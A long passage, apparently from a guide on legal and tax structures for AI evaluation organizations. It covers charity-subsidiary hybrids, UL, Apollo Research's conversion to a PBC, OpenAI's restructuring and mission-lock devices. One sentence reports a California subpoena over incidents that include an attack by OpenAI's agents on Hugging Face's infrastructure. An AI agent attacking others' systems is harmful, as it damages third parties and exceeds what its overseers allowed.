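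That hope lets a company pay staff partly in **equity** (shares or options to buy them). Weiss notes that startups use equity to hire talented people for below-market salaries. If an evaluator gave a researcher 0.5% of the company and later sold for $100 million, the researcher could receive up to $500,000. Dilution from new shares, and any amount investors were entitled to take first, would reduce that sum. A charity can offer the same researcher only pay and benefits.

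Equity also gives staff a reason to keep clients happy. If investors valued the evaluator at five times its yearly fees, losing the $1 million client would cut its value by $5 million. A researcher who owned 0.5% would lose $25,000 on paper if reporting the finding drove the client away. A charity's staff might worry about their jobs, but they wouldn't own shares.

Investors' capital lets a company hire and build before it has customers, as Irregular did with its $80 million. But venture investors expect most of their startups to fail and need a few enormous successes to make up for the losses. An evaluator with five possible clients is unlikely to become that successful by testing unreleased models. Its investors will probably care more about the monitoring tool, which it could sell to thousands of businesses.

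Founders may also get tax relief when they sell their shares, because Section 1202 of the tax code lets shareholders exclude some or all of their gain on "qualified small business stock" from federal income tax. The shares must come from a corporation that pays its own tax, so a public benefit corporation can qualify just as an ordinary company can. The company must be fairly small when it issues the shares, and holders must generally keep them for five years to exclude the whole gain. A founder who excludes a $10 million gain that would otherwise be taxed at 20% saves $2 million.

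An evaluator may not qualify for this relief and should get advice before counting on it. Section 1202 excludes businesses that provide services in fields such as engineering and consulting, or whose main asset is the reputation or skill of their employees. A company that mostly sells tests by well-known researchers could be excluded, while one that mostly sells monitoring software has a better chance of qualifying.

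## Pairing a charity with a company

A charity has no shares to sell, and a company would lose most of its grants. A hybrid structure uses two legal entities so that an organization can seek both investment and grants. The hypothetical evaluator could keep its $5 million in grants in a charity and put the developers' fees, the monitoring tool or both into a company.

### Three arrangements

A charity can own a company:

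> Donors → charity → owns shares in → company ← customers

The company pays corporate tax on its profit and can send the rest to the charity as dividends. The charity elects the company's directors, so it can replace a board that drifts from the mission. Underwriters Laboratories, the product safety tester, now works this way.

The two can also be separate bodies joined only by a license or another contract:

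> Donors → charity → licenses software to → company ← customers and investors

Here the charity might license its test environments to a company founded by its former engineers, in return for a royalty. The contract would be its only means of controlling the company. The charity could reserve the right to end the license if the company sold the environments to developers as training material, but it could not dismiss the company's directors. The threat of ending the license would no longer deter the company once it had written its own replacement software.

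Finally, a charity can skip the company and sell or give away a product itself:

> Donors → charity ← users of its product

The nonprofit Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analyzing what AI agents did. It describes its products as part of its charitable work, meant to make oversight tools widely available to businesses, governments, other nonprofits and the public. Its policy lets it accept money from AI developers for products as well as evaluations.

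A charity that runs a product in-house needs only one board and one set of accounts. If Docent furthers Transluce's exempt purpose, any income from it is untaxed. But Transluce cannot sell shares in Docent to pay for more engineers, as a startup with a similar tool could.

### Keeping the two apart

The IRS normally treats a charity's subsidiary as a separate taxpayer if the subsidiary has a real business purpose and the charity does not run it from day to day. If the charity does run it, the IRS can attribute the subsidiary's work to the charity. The confidential tests would then threaten the charity's tax exemption as if the charity had done them itself.

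The charity may do what any majority shareholder does, such as electing directors or voting on a merger. It should not choose the subsidiary's customers or approve its test reports. The two boards may overlap, but each needs some members who do not serve on the other, so that each side has its own negotiator. Each entity needs its own bank account, books and contracts. Staff who work for both should record the time they spend on each.

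In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024), the lawyer Jesse Finfrock explains that a charity must receive at least fair market value for anything it transfers to the company, including intellectual property, which is notoriously hard to value. Finfrock recommends separate lawyers for the charity and the company, even in early negotiations.

Suppose the subsidiary uses the charity's test environments for free, and a license would be worth $300,000 a year. If the charity owns the whole company, it keeps the full value of the free license. If investors own 40%, the charity is in effect giving them $120,000 a year.

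Finfrock expects division between the charity and the company if the charity's staff earn less, particularly if the company grants equity. For example, a researcher who writes public reports might work beside a colleague who owns 0.5% of the subsidiary. Giving both of them shares would close the gap, but the researcher would then have a financial stake in keeping the subsidiary's customers happy.

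### How money gets back to the charity

Section 512 of the U.S. tax code excludes dividends from unrelated business income, so the charity normally owes no tax on them. The company has already paid 21% tax on the profit it distributes. Gains from selling the shares are generally excluded too. Both exclusions can shrink if the charity borrowed money to buy the shares.

The charity usually pays no tax on rent, interest and royalties either, and the company can deduct these payments, unlike dividends. Section 512(b)(13) prevents a charity from avoiding tax on most of its subsidiary's profit by charging it a large royalty, if the charity owns more than 50% of the company's stock by votes or value.

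Suppose a charity's subsidiary earns $800,000 and pays the charity a $300,000 royalty. The royalty lowers the subsidiary's tax from $168,000 to $105,000. But the charity must add the royalty to its unrelated business income, and after the $1,000 deduction it owes $62,790. The total tax is $167,790, so the royalty saves just $210. If the charity owned only half of the company, the royalty would be untaxed and the two would save $63,000.

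The rule applies only to the extent that the payment reduces income that would have been unrelated business income if the charity had earned it directly. A royalty from a subsidiary that only published evaluations might therefore fall outside the rule. But the charity would have little reason to set up such a subsidiary, since it could do the same work itself without owing tax.

### If the charity becomes a private foundation

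Owning a company becomes much riskier if the charity loses its public charity status and becomes a private foundation. Under section 4943 of the tax code, a private foundation and its insiders, including its directors and largest donors, may together hold only 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and a further 200% if it still does not dispose of them.

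Suppose the evaluator became a private foundation while owning all of a $10 million subsidiary. It would have to dispose of $8 million of the shares, and the 10% tax on them would be $800,000, as much as the subsidiary's yearly profit before tax. If the foundation's directors personally owned 15% of a company, the foundation could keep only 5%. The law allows time to sell in some cases, and it has exceptions for businesses related to the foundation's purpose and, on strict conditions, for wholly owned companies that give all their profit to charity.

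A successful subsidiary can help cause this problem because, under the grants test, dividends count toward a charity's total support but not its public support. The evaluator in the earlier example had $10.5 million of public support out of $25 million over five years, or 42%. Dividends of about $1.4 million a year would lower that share to one third, and anything more would leave the evaluator relying on the 10% fallback. A charity with a profitable subsidiary therefore needs to keep recruiting donors.

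### Moving the $3 million in fees

Suppose the evaluator moves all its confidential tests into a wholly owned subsidiary. The tests still bring in $3 million and cost $2.2 million. Before any new overhead, the tax would be almost the same as if the charity ran the tests itself.

But the subsidiary would need its own board, accounts, insurance and legal advice. If these cost $150,000 a year, its profit would be $650,000. After paying $136,500 in tax, it could pay a dividend of at most $513,500 from that year's profit. The charity would have $118,710 less each year than if it had kept the tests.

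| | Tests stay in the charity | Tests move to a wholly owned subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra overhead | None | $150,000 |
| Tax | $167,790 | $136,500 |
| Left for the charity | $632,210 | $513,500 |
| Risk to the exemption | Confidential work is 37.5% of revenue and may look too commercial or too useful to developers | Lower, if the charity keeps its distance and charges fair prices |
| Raising capital | Grants and loans only | The subsidiary can also sell shares |

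Any published evaluations should stay behind, because the subsidiary would have to pay tax on work that had been tax-free in the charity.

The monitoring tool is a better candidate for the move, because a subsidiary that ran both businesses could deduct the tool's losses from its profit on the tests. In the earlier example, where the tool lost $200,000, this would save $41,790 in tax before counting the extra overhead.

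The subsidiary could also raise money for the tool. Investors might pay $10 million for 40% of the subsidiary, leaving the charity with 60% of the shares and of any dividend. If a second round of investors then bought new shares making up 20% of the company, the charity's stake would fall to 48%, and it could lose a shareholder vote unless its shares carried extra votes.

At this size, the evaluator has no tax reason to set up a subsidiary. It would pay roughly $119,000 a year to protect its exemption and be able to sell shares. That could be worthwhile if it expected the confidential work to outgrow the grants, or if it had investors ready to fund the monitor. Otherwise, it would do better to keep the tests in the charity and turn down those with little research value.

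### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent among safety testers, though it is far larger than any AI evaluator. It began in 1894 as part of the nonprofit Underwriters Electrical Bureau, according to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025*. It remained a nonprofit after losing its 1943 tax case, and in 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions.

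A reorganization in November 2021 left three bodies:

> UL Research Institutes → controls → UL Standards & Engagement → owns most of → UL Solutions ← customers

UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that studies threats to human safety. It controls another nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, as its sole member, without owning shares in it. UL Standards & Engagement writes safety standards and campaigns for safety policies. UL Solutions, a company, does the testing and certification. It has more than 80,000 customers and had about $3.1 billion in revenue in 2025. That year it launched AI safety certification services, so it may end up competing with AI evaluators.

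The charity UL Standards & Engagement was the only stockholder of UL Solutions until the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The charity sold all the shares in the offering, at $28 each (UL Solutions, 2024). The sale raised $1.08 billion, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2024), and none of it went to the company. The charity said it would spend all its net proceeds on its charitable mission, including standards and advocacy, and on supporting research at UL Research Institutes.

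The charity has kept selling shares in the company. In September 2024 it offered another 20 million at $49 each, according to Latham & Watkins (2024). The company's later share counts imply that the banks also used their option to buy 3 million more, which would bring the charity's sales in 2024 to about $2.2 billion before fees. UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) covers a further sale of 12.5 million shares in December 2025.

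These sales have barely reduced the charity's voting power, because its Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. The share counts in the table come from UL Solutions (2025) and the company's *Proxy Statement* of April 2026, and the figures for earlier dates are calculated backward from those counts.

| Date | Shares the charity held | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
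|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2024 listing | 200 million | 100% | 100% |
| Just after the listing | 161.1 million | 80.6% | 97.6% |
| October 2025 | 138.1 million | 68.8% | 95.7% |
| March 2026 | 123.8 million | 61.5% | 94.1% |

In November 2026 the company agreed to buy back about 1.6 million more shares from the charity for roughly $130 million, according to EconoTimes' *UL Solutions Agrees to Buy Worldly in $350 Million Enterprise-Value Deal*.

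The charity's special control lasts until April 16, 2031, or until the charity holds fewer than 56,395,500 Class B shares, whichever comes first. The company has about 201 million shares in total, so the charity could sell down to 28% of the company before 2031 and still cast about 80% of the votes. After that date, it can name two directors if it has at least 20% of the votes, or one if it has at least 10%.

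For now, the charity names 4 of the company's 12 directors. The company also needs the charity's written consent for most mergers and to enter lines of business outside testing and advisory work, change its dividend policy, or hire a new chief executive. None of these vetoes covers individual customers or test results, so they are a reasonable model of control without day-to-day management.

Contracts also connect the two. In 2025 UL Solutions paid $22 million for access to the charities' library of standards, and it earned about $3 million from providing them with office services, laboratory work, facilities and employee benefits. The company also owns the UL mark, which it licenses to the charities for free. An AI evaluator's name should probably belong to the charity instead, so that a buyer of the company cannot also acquire the charity's reputation.

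### Depending on the customers' money

The weak point of this structure is that the charity's research comes to depend on a subsidiary whose customers it judges. UL Solutions warns its investors that the charities might publish research that reflects badly on its customers' products, or standards that force customers to redesign them, and that those customers could respond in ways that hurt its business. The public has reason for the opposite concern, that the charities will hold back to protect their income.

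All four directors the charity named to the company's board also sit on the board of at least one of the two charities. James Shannon chairs both UL Solutions and UL Standards & Engagement. James Dollive, a trustee of UL Research Institutes, owned 79,160 company shares in March 2026, worth about $6.3 million at the price of the November buyback. UL Solutions counts both as independent directors under stock exchange rules, but those rules cover independence from the company's management, not whether a research charity's trustee should profit when the manufacturers the charity studies are satisfied customers of the company. An AI evaluator could avoid this by paying such directors in cash instead of shares.

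Defenders of the arrangement can reply that dividends are steadier than grants. UL Solutions paid $0.13 a share in the third quarter of 2025, or about $18 million on the charity's stake at the time (UL Solutions, 2025). At that rate, the charity would receive about $72 million a year without having to raise it from donors. Grants also put pressure on an evaluator, especially one that gets $15 million of its $25 million in funding from one person.

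This is a good reply for Underwriters Laboratories, which has 80,000 customers and can afford to lose the maker of a dangerous battery. The hypothetical evaluator's subsidiary has only a handful of customers, and if the one that pays $1 million left because of a bad report, the subsidiary would lose about a third of its profit from testing. The charity could cope at first, because a dividend of $513,500 would be less than a tenth of its income, but the pressure to keep customers would grow as the subsidiary became more successful.

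The charity could sell some of its shares and invest the money elsewhere, as an endowment that no developer can threaten, but each sale would reduce its control of the subsidiary. It could also disclose the subsidiary's fees as if it had received them itself. Transluce already applies similar reasoning to donors. If substantially the same people run an organization and an AI developer, as with the OpenAI Foundation, Transluce's policy counts the organization's money as money from a developer.

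The charity is better protected if the subsidiary sells to customers the charity does not test. Revenue from a monitoring tool sold to thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms could fund research on frontier models without giving any developer much influence over the results, as long as developers did not become the tool's biggest buyers.

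## Turning a charity's project into a company

The hypothetical evaluator might start as a charity and later decide that its monitoring tool, or the whole organization, would do better as a company. It could set up a subsidiary, but founders who want to own most of the shares need a separate company. Since a charity cannot merge into a PBC, the founders would normally form a new company that buys what it needs from the charity.

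Money and property given for charity must stay devoted to charitable purposes. If a charity sells its software to its founders' company, the company must therefore pay fair market value, meaning the price that a well-informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were forced to deal. The cash then takes the software's place among the charity's assets. A discount would be a gift from the charity's donors to the company's shareholders.

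### How the sale works

Suppose the evaluator's founders form a PBC to take over the monitoring tool, and will own 60% of it. A careful sale would go in this order:

1. The charity lists everything the company will take. Code and test data are the obvious items, but the evaluator's name and its contracts with customers may be worth more.
2. It sets aside restricted grants. If $400,000 remains from a grant to publish risk assessments, the charity must spend it on risk assessments unless the donor agrees to another charitable use.
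3. It hires an independent appraiser. The charity should choose the appraiser itself rather than leave the choice to the company.
4. Directors with no stake in the company decide whether to sell. If all the charity's directors are founders, it needs to appoint new ones first.
5. The charity notifies the state attorney general, if state law requires it.
6. The company pays.
7. The charity decides how to use the money, and whether to carry on or to pass what is left to another charity and close.

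If the evaluator is still a fiscally sponsored project, the sponsor usually owns the assets and is therefore the seller. This makes the fourth step easier, because the sponsor's directors are less likely to own shares in the new company.

The rules on notice vary by state, and more than one state's rules may apply to a charity. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes the state attorney general's authority over charitable assets. That authority extends to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. An evaluator incorporated in Delaware with an office in San Francisco should check both states' rules.

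### What insiders risk if the price is too low

Section 4958 of the tax code, which taxes overpaid founders, also applies when insiders buy a charity's property for less than it is worth. A company counts as an insider if the charity's insiders hold more than 35% of the company's votes, so the founders' new PBC would be one.

Suppose the monitoring tool is worth $2 million and the company pays $1.2 million. At the rates in the IRS training text *An Introduction to I.R.C. 4958 (Intermediate Sanctions)*, the buyer would owe 25% of the $800,000 discount, or $200,000. It would also have to correct the underpayment, normally by paying the missing $800,000 with interest. If it did not do so in time, it would owe another 200%, or $1.6 million. Directors who approved the sale knowing the price was too low would owe a 10% tax, but the law caps it at $20,000 for the whole transaction.

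The charity can protect everyone involved by creating a presumption that the price is fair. *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness*, a chapter in a 2002 legal handbook, sets out three conditions:

- People with no conflict of interest must approve the sale in advance.
- They must rely on suitable evidence of what comparable property is worth, such as an independent appraisal or competing bids.
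- They must record the reasons for their decision when they make it.

The IRS can still challenge the price, but it needs evidence strong enough to outweigh the charity's. An appraisal that the founders commission a year after the sale would not create the presumption.

These rules apply to public charities. A private foundation generally cannot sell property to a company its insiders control, even at a fair price, so an evaluator that might fail the public support test should settle its status before planning a sale.

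### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is the clearest example of an AI evaluator that began as a charity's project and became a company. It launched in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, under the fiscal sponsorship of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. It planned to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months.

In its launch post, Apollo Research was already considering becoming a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it found a product that both made money and increased safety. Apollo thought it might sell audits, red teaming or tools for examining models, but it worried that maximizing profit from these would create "obvious perverse incentives". It wrote that, ideally, philanthropists or governments would pay for everything.

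Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later gave another $2,178,700 for general support. The two grants total about $3.7 million.

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a PBC. It gave three main reasons:

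- Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it.
- Safety research and tools were far behind what frontier AI required, and a PBC could grow faster.
- Apollo expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

A separate product team would build its monitor for coding agents.

The company bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a value set by an outside appraiser. 50Y led the seed round, and other backers included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted. Apollo reserved seats on its board for directors who would put the mission first. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

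Apollo said it had told foundations throughout that it might become a PBC, and the launch post supports this. A donor who read the post in 2023 could see that Apollo might become a company and roughly what it would sell.

The nonprofit's future was still unsettled at the time of the announcement. Apollo said only that the remaining money would go toward the nonprofit's mission, for example to build the field of AI evaluation or study how models come to scheme.

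The announcement leaves out several facts that an outsider would need to judge the sale. Apollo did not publish the price, the appraiser's name or method, a list of what it bought, the size of the seed round, or the names of the people who approved the sale for the nonprofit. Companies rarely publish such details, and their absence doesn't suggest that the price was unfair. But Apollo had more reason than most companies to publish them, because its work depends on persuading people not to take AI developers' safety claims on trust.

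So far, little evidence suggests that the change reduced the priority of research. By May 2026, Apollo Research had moved its research agenda from testing models for scheming toward studying whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, work that is further from anything it could sell. Four months is too short to show how investors will affect its choices.

### Luthien

Luthien, a small organization that builds products for AI coding agents, converted much earlier in its life. It wanted to join Seldon Lab, a startup program that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profits. Luthien also complained that grants arrived too slowly for its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether gifts to it would be tax-deductible.

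Luthien had fewer assets to deal with than Apollo. It contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and handled grants case by case. The PBC had no IP to buy because the founders had assigned their inventions and code directly to it when they incorporated it. The founders planned to keep control in early funding rounds through shares with extra votes.

Converting early avoids most of the valuation problem, but assigning the founders' work to the company does not always settle who owns that work. If a grant to the nonprofit paid the founders while they wrote some of the code, the nonprofit might have a claim to that code. Luthien did not say whether this had happened. Founders who expect to convert should record which work each grant pays for, since those records are much harder to reconstruct once a product is valuable.

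### OpenAI

OpenAI is far larger than any evaluator, but its restructuring shows what attorneys general can demand when a charity gives up part of a business. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and was entitled to any profit above a cap on investors' returns.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC run the business while the nonprofit hired its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business. News reports at the time put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation.

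Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. After pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two offices then negotiated further terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

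Under those terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the PBC and can remove them. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary balancing rule for PBCs. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board.

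The foundation must also approve any change to the PBC's mission and any sale of the company. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving either, and pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the plan. The PBC must give the foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff for free, and if they disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation decides. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the California agreement without the attorney general's consent.

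Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the three structures:

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints PBC directors and can block safety and security decisions |
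| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost no power to | Yes, through the foundation's powers and the agreed terms |

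The coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It had several specific concerns:

- Almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.
- Other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.
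- The foundation receives extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make it favor speed over caution.
- OpenAI has not published enough about those shares or the old profit caps to show whether the foundation got a fair deal.

California did not publish its own finding on whether the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Its agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

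A year later, overlapping boards were still the critics' main complaint. The agreement required a second director who served only on the foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the foundation's other nine directors still sat on both boards. The site also objects to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which three of OpenAI's leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, held shares.

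The foundation's powers are worth having even though its independence is weak, as critics say. A future board could use them, and the attorneys general can go to court if the current board neglects them. But a state is unlikely to spend a year negotiating over a $2 million software sale, so the evaluator's own directors would have to do most of the bargaining.

### Musk's lawsuit and the 2026 investigations

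Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later sued over its turn toward profit, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

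The court dismissed Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI had argued that the time limit was three years for the first claim and two for the second, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable assets. Musk announced an appeal, but Gonzalez Rogers suggested it would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

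The case therefore gives little guidance on when a charity's founders may move its work into a company. Its practical lesson is that donors who don't object early may lose the chance to be heard.

State officials opened other investigations in 2026. In June, after OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, 42 attorneys general opened an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In late September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena over incidents involving its AI models, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Officials did not announce either investigation as a review of the restructuring terms.

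### Who gets the gain?

One objection to conversions like Apollo's is that philanthropists pay for research while it is risky and unprofitable, and investors then take most of the gain. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten warned that approving OpenAI's plans would encourage "stealth for profits", which would collect donations and avoid tax while hiding their intention to become companies. The reader thought honest spin-offs were sensible, for instance when a cancer charity invents a useful test and needs a company to produce it at scale.

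Apollo's early notice is a good answer to the charge of stealth. But warning donors about a sale does not make the price fair.

Charging a fair price answers the rest of the objection if the charity is selling something separate that other buyers might want, such as a finished monitoring tool with paying customers. If the hypothetical evaluator sold its tool for $2 million, it could pay for four more evaluations at $440,000 each. The donors' money would again fund the charity's work, and any later gain would reward investors for risking their own money.

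The answer is weaker if most of the value lies in things the charity cannot sell. An evaluator's best assets may be its researchers and the trust that developers place in them. Grants supported the researchers while they earned that trust, but the charity cannot charge the company when they leave to join it. It can charge for its name and its contracts, which is a good reason to put both on the list of assets.

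Early-stage research is also hard to price. Appraisers normally consider what it would cost to rebuild an asset, what similar assets have sold for, and what income the asset should produce. For an early monitoring tool, these methods can give very different valuations. Rebuilding it might cost $1 million, but there may be few sales of similar tools, and their prices are often private.

Estimating the income mostly means guessing the odds of success. Suppose the tool has a 5% chance of being worth $100 million in five years and is otherwise worthless. If the appraiser discounts the future value by 25% a year to reflect risk and delay, the tool is worth about $1.6 million today. With a 10% chance, it is worth about $3.3 million. No appraiser can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% one, so even a valuation made in good faith could easily be wrong by half.

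Courts also find this difficult. The first U.S. Tax Court decision under section 4958 concerned a family that had moved its home health care charities into companies it owned. Mayer's *The Tax Court Decides the Opening Skirmish in Intermediate Sanctions Litigation* describes the opinion as focused on valuation. The court found that the family had paid too little, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2006.

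A funding round gives the charity's directors better evidence of what a project is worth. Suppose the company buys the tool for $1 million, and a month later investors pay $10 million for 40% of the company. That price values the company at $15 million before the investment. Much of that value may come from the team and its plans, but if the tool is the company's only product, the directors would struggle to explain why the charity received so little. They should ask about any talks with investors before agreeing on a price. Apollo announced its purchase and its seed round together but published neither figure, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

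The charity can also reduce the guesswork by taking part of the price in shares. If it received $1 million in cash and 10% of the company, and the company was later sold for $100 million, the charity would get another $10 million, less any dilution. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake works in a similar way. The drawback, which Underwriters Laboratories also faces, is that part of the charity's wealth would depend on the company's customers.

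To avoid giving the charity a permanent stake, the company could promise it a top-up payment of $2 million if anyone bought or invested in the company at a valuation above $20 million within five years. That would be safer than shares if the company's main customers were the developers whose models the charity tests.

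## Writing a mission lock: the devices and how each can be undone

When a charity's project becomes a company, paying the charity a fair price protects donors' money but does not make the company keep publishing unfavorable findings about its customers. Founders who want it to keep doing so need a mission lock, a legal device meant to stop later owners or managers from abandoning the company's purpose.

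Each device gives someone power over certain decisions, and someone can usually take that power away. Judging a device requires knowing who holds the power, which decisions trigger it, and whose vote can remove it.

| Device | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Whose vote removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in the charter | The board, which interprets it | Decisions that affect the mission | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter requires more |
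| Mission director | One board member | Board votes | Whoever elects the director |
| Share class that elects directors | The holder of those shares | Choosing or removing those directors | The holder, unless the company can buy the shares back |
| Founders' extra votes | The founders | Every shareholder vote | The founders, though new shares can dilute them |
| Veto share | An outside body | Listed decisions, such as a sale | The holder, unless the company can buy the share back |
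| Perpetual purpose trust | Trustees | Every shareholder vote | No one outside the trust, unless its terms allow it |
| Capped returns | Whoever receives the money above the cap | Payouts above the cap | The board and shareholders, unless the recipient has a veto |
| Promise in a grant agreement | The funder | A breach while the agreement lasts | The funder, by waiving it |

### The purpose clause

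The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the same steps to change a company's purpose as to drop its PBC status. If the founders again hold 40% of the votes and the investors 60%, the investors cannot propose the change themselves, but they can usually elect a board that will.

The charter can require more than a simple majority to change the mission, and only that larger vote can then repeal the requirement. This protects the mission only while people who care about it own enough shares to block a change. Under a two-thirds rule, investors with 60% of the votes cannot change the mission alone, but they can if a later funding round cuts the founders' votes to 30% and leaves the investors with 70%.

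Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) require a supermajority vote to weaken their mission, though the rule is easy to adopt. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture fund, cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs trading on US markets. Only four had such a rule, although 13 of the others required a supermajority to change other parts of their charters.

Companies can also get around a badly drafted rule. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a two-thirds voting rule that did not mention moving to another state. According to Variant, the Delaware Court of Chancery therefore let it reincorporate in Nevada with a simple majority vote. A merger can also avoid the rule, because the merged company may have a different charter. A careful clause covers mergers, conversions and moves to another state as well as amendments.

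### Apollo's mission directors

Apollo Research reserves the third seat on its board for a "mission director", and will reserve the sixth too if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

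Mission directors cannot win a vote without support from other directors. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, which probably applies to Apollo, a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of three, the other two directors can outvote the one mission director, and on a board of six, the other four can outvote the two mission directors. The mission directors also could not prevent a vote by staying away, because the others would still have a quorum.

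On the board of three, the mission director and one allied director would have a majority. On the board of six, two mission directors and one ally could force a 3–3 tie, which would block a proposal but not pass one.

A charter can give some directors more votes than others. If Apollo's mission directors had two votes each on certain decisions, they could block those decisions with a tie, 2–2 on the smaller board or 4–4 on the larger one. With three votes each, they could win 3–2 or 6–4.

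Directors' special voting powers, such as vetoes and tie-breaking votes, belong in the charter. The law firm Mintz says the rule on unequal voting matters for directors' vetoes as well as extra votes, though venture funds and their lawyers usually think of it only in terms of extra votes. LexPlug's *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* summarizes a case in which a Delaware judge rejected a chairman's tie-breaking vote because it appeared only in the company's bylaws.

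Apollo's announcement mentions no extra votes, vetoes or special information rights for mission directors, and it does not say who appoints or can remove them. Apollo was still working on other governance mechanisms at the time, so it may have added some of these since. Anyone can check for extra votes in the charter, which is a public filing. A veto in a private agreement with shareholders would be harder to find.

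Delaware directors have a strong right to information even without a special clause. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* describes a 2019 decision holding that directors have "virtually unfettered" rights to inspect the company's records, and should generally have at least as much access as the rest of the board. A mission director could therefore ask to see a test result that management had shelved. However, directors normally owe the company confidentiality, so the mission director could object at a board meeting but might not be free to tell the public.

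Investors may also be able to remove the mission director. By default, shareholders with a majority of votes can remove a director without giving a reason. If ordinary shareholders elect the mission director, investors with a majority can therefore dismiss the person who is supposed to restrain them. They may also be able to enlarge the board. If a mission director with two votes could block the other two directors by tying 2–2, adding one more ordinary director would let the others win 3–2.

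### A share that elects directors

A separate class of shares can make a mission director harder to remove. If the charter lets that class elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The class also gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would weaken its rights.

These shares need not be worth much. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1966), two families had equal voting power in Giant Food and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlocks, the company created one $10 share that could elect a fifth director but had no right to dividends. The court upheld the arrangement because Delaware law allows shares that carry votes but no right to profit.

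But the Giant Food share would have made a poor mission lock. Four of the five directors could vote to buy it back for $10, so the families' directors could end the arrangement whenever they all agreed.

The share's holder also did not stay neutral. The company had given the share to its own lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who used it to elect himself to the board. Shareholders later approved a 15-year contract for him at $67,600 a year, plus options on 25,000 shares, and he voted his $10 share in favor. Soon afterward, in 1964, the directors made him president by a 3–2 vote, with one family's two directors opposed. An evaluator should bar the holder of such a share from taking money or a job from the company.

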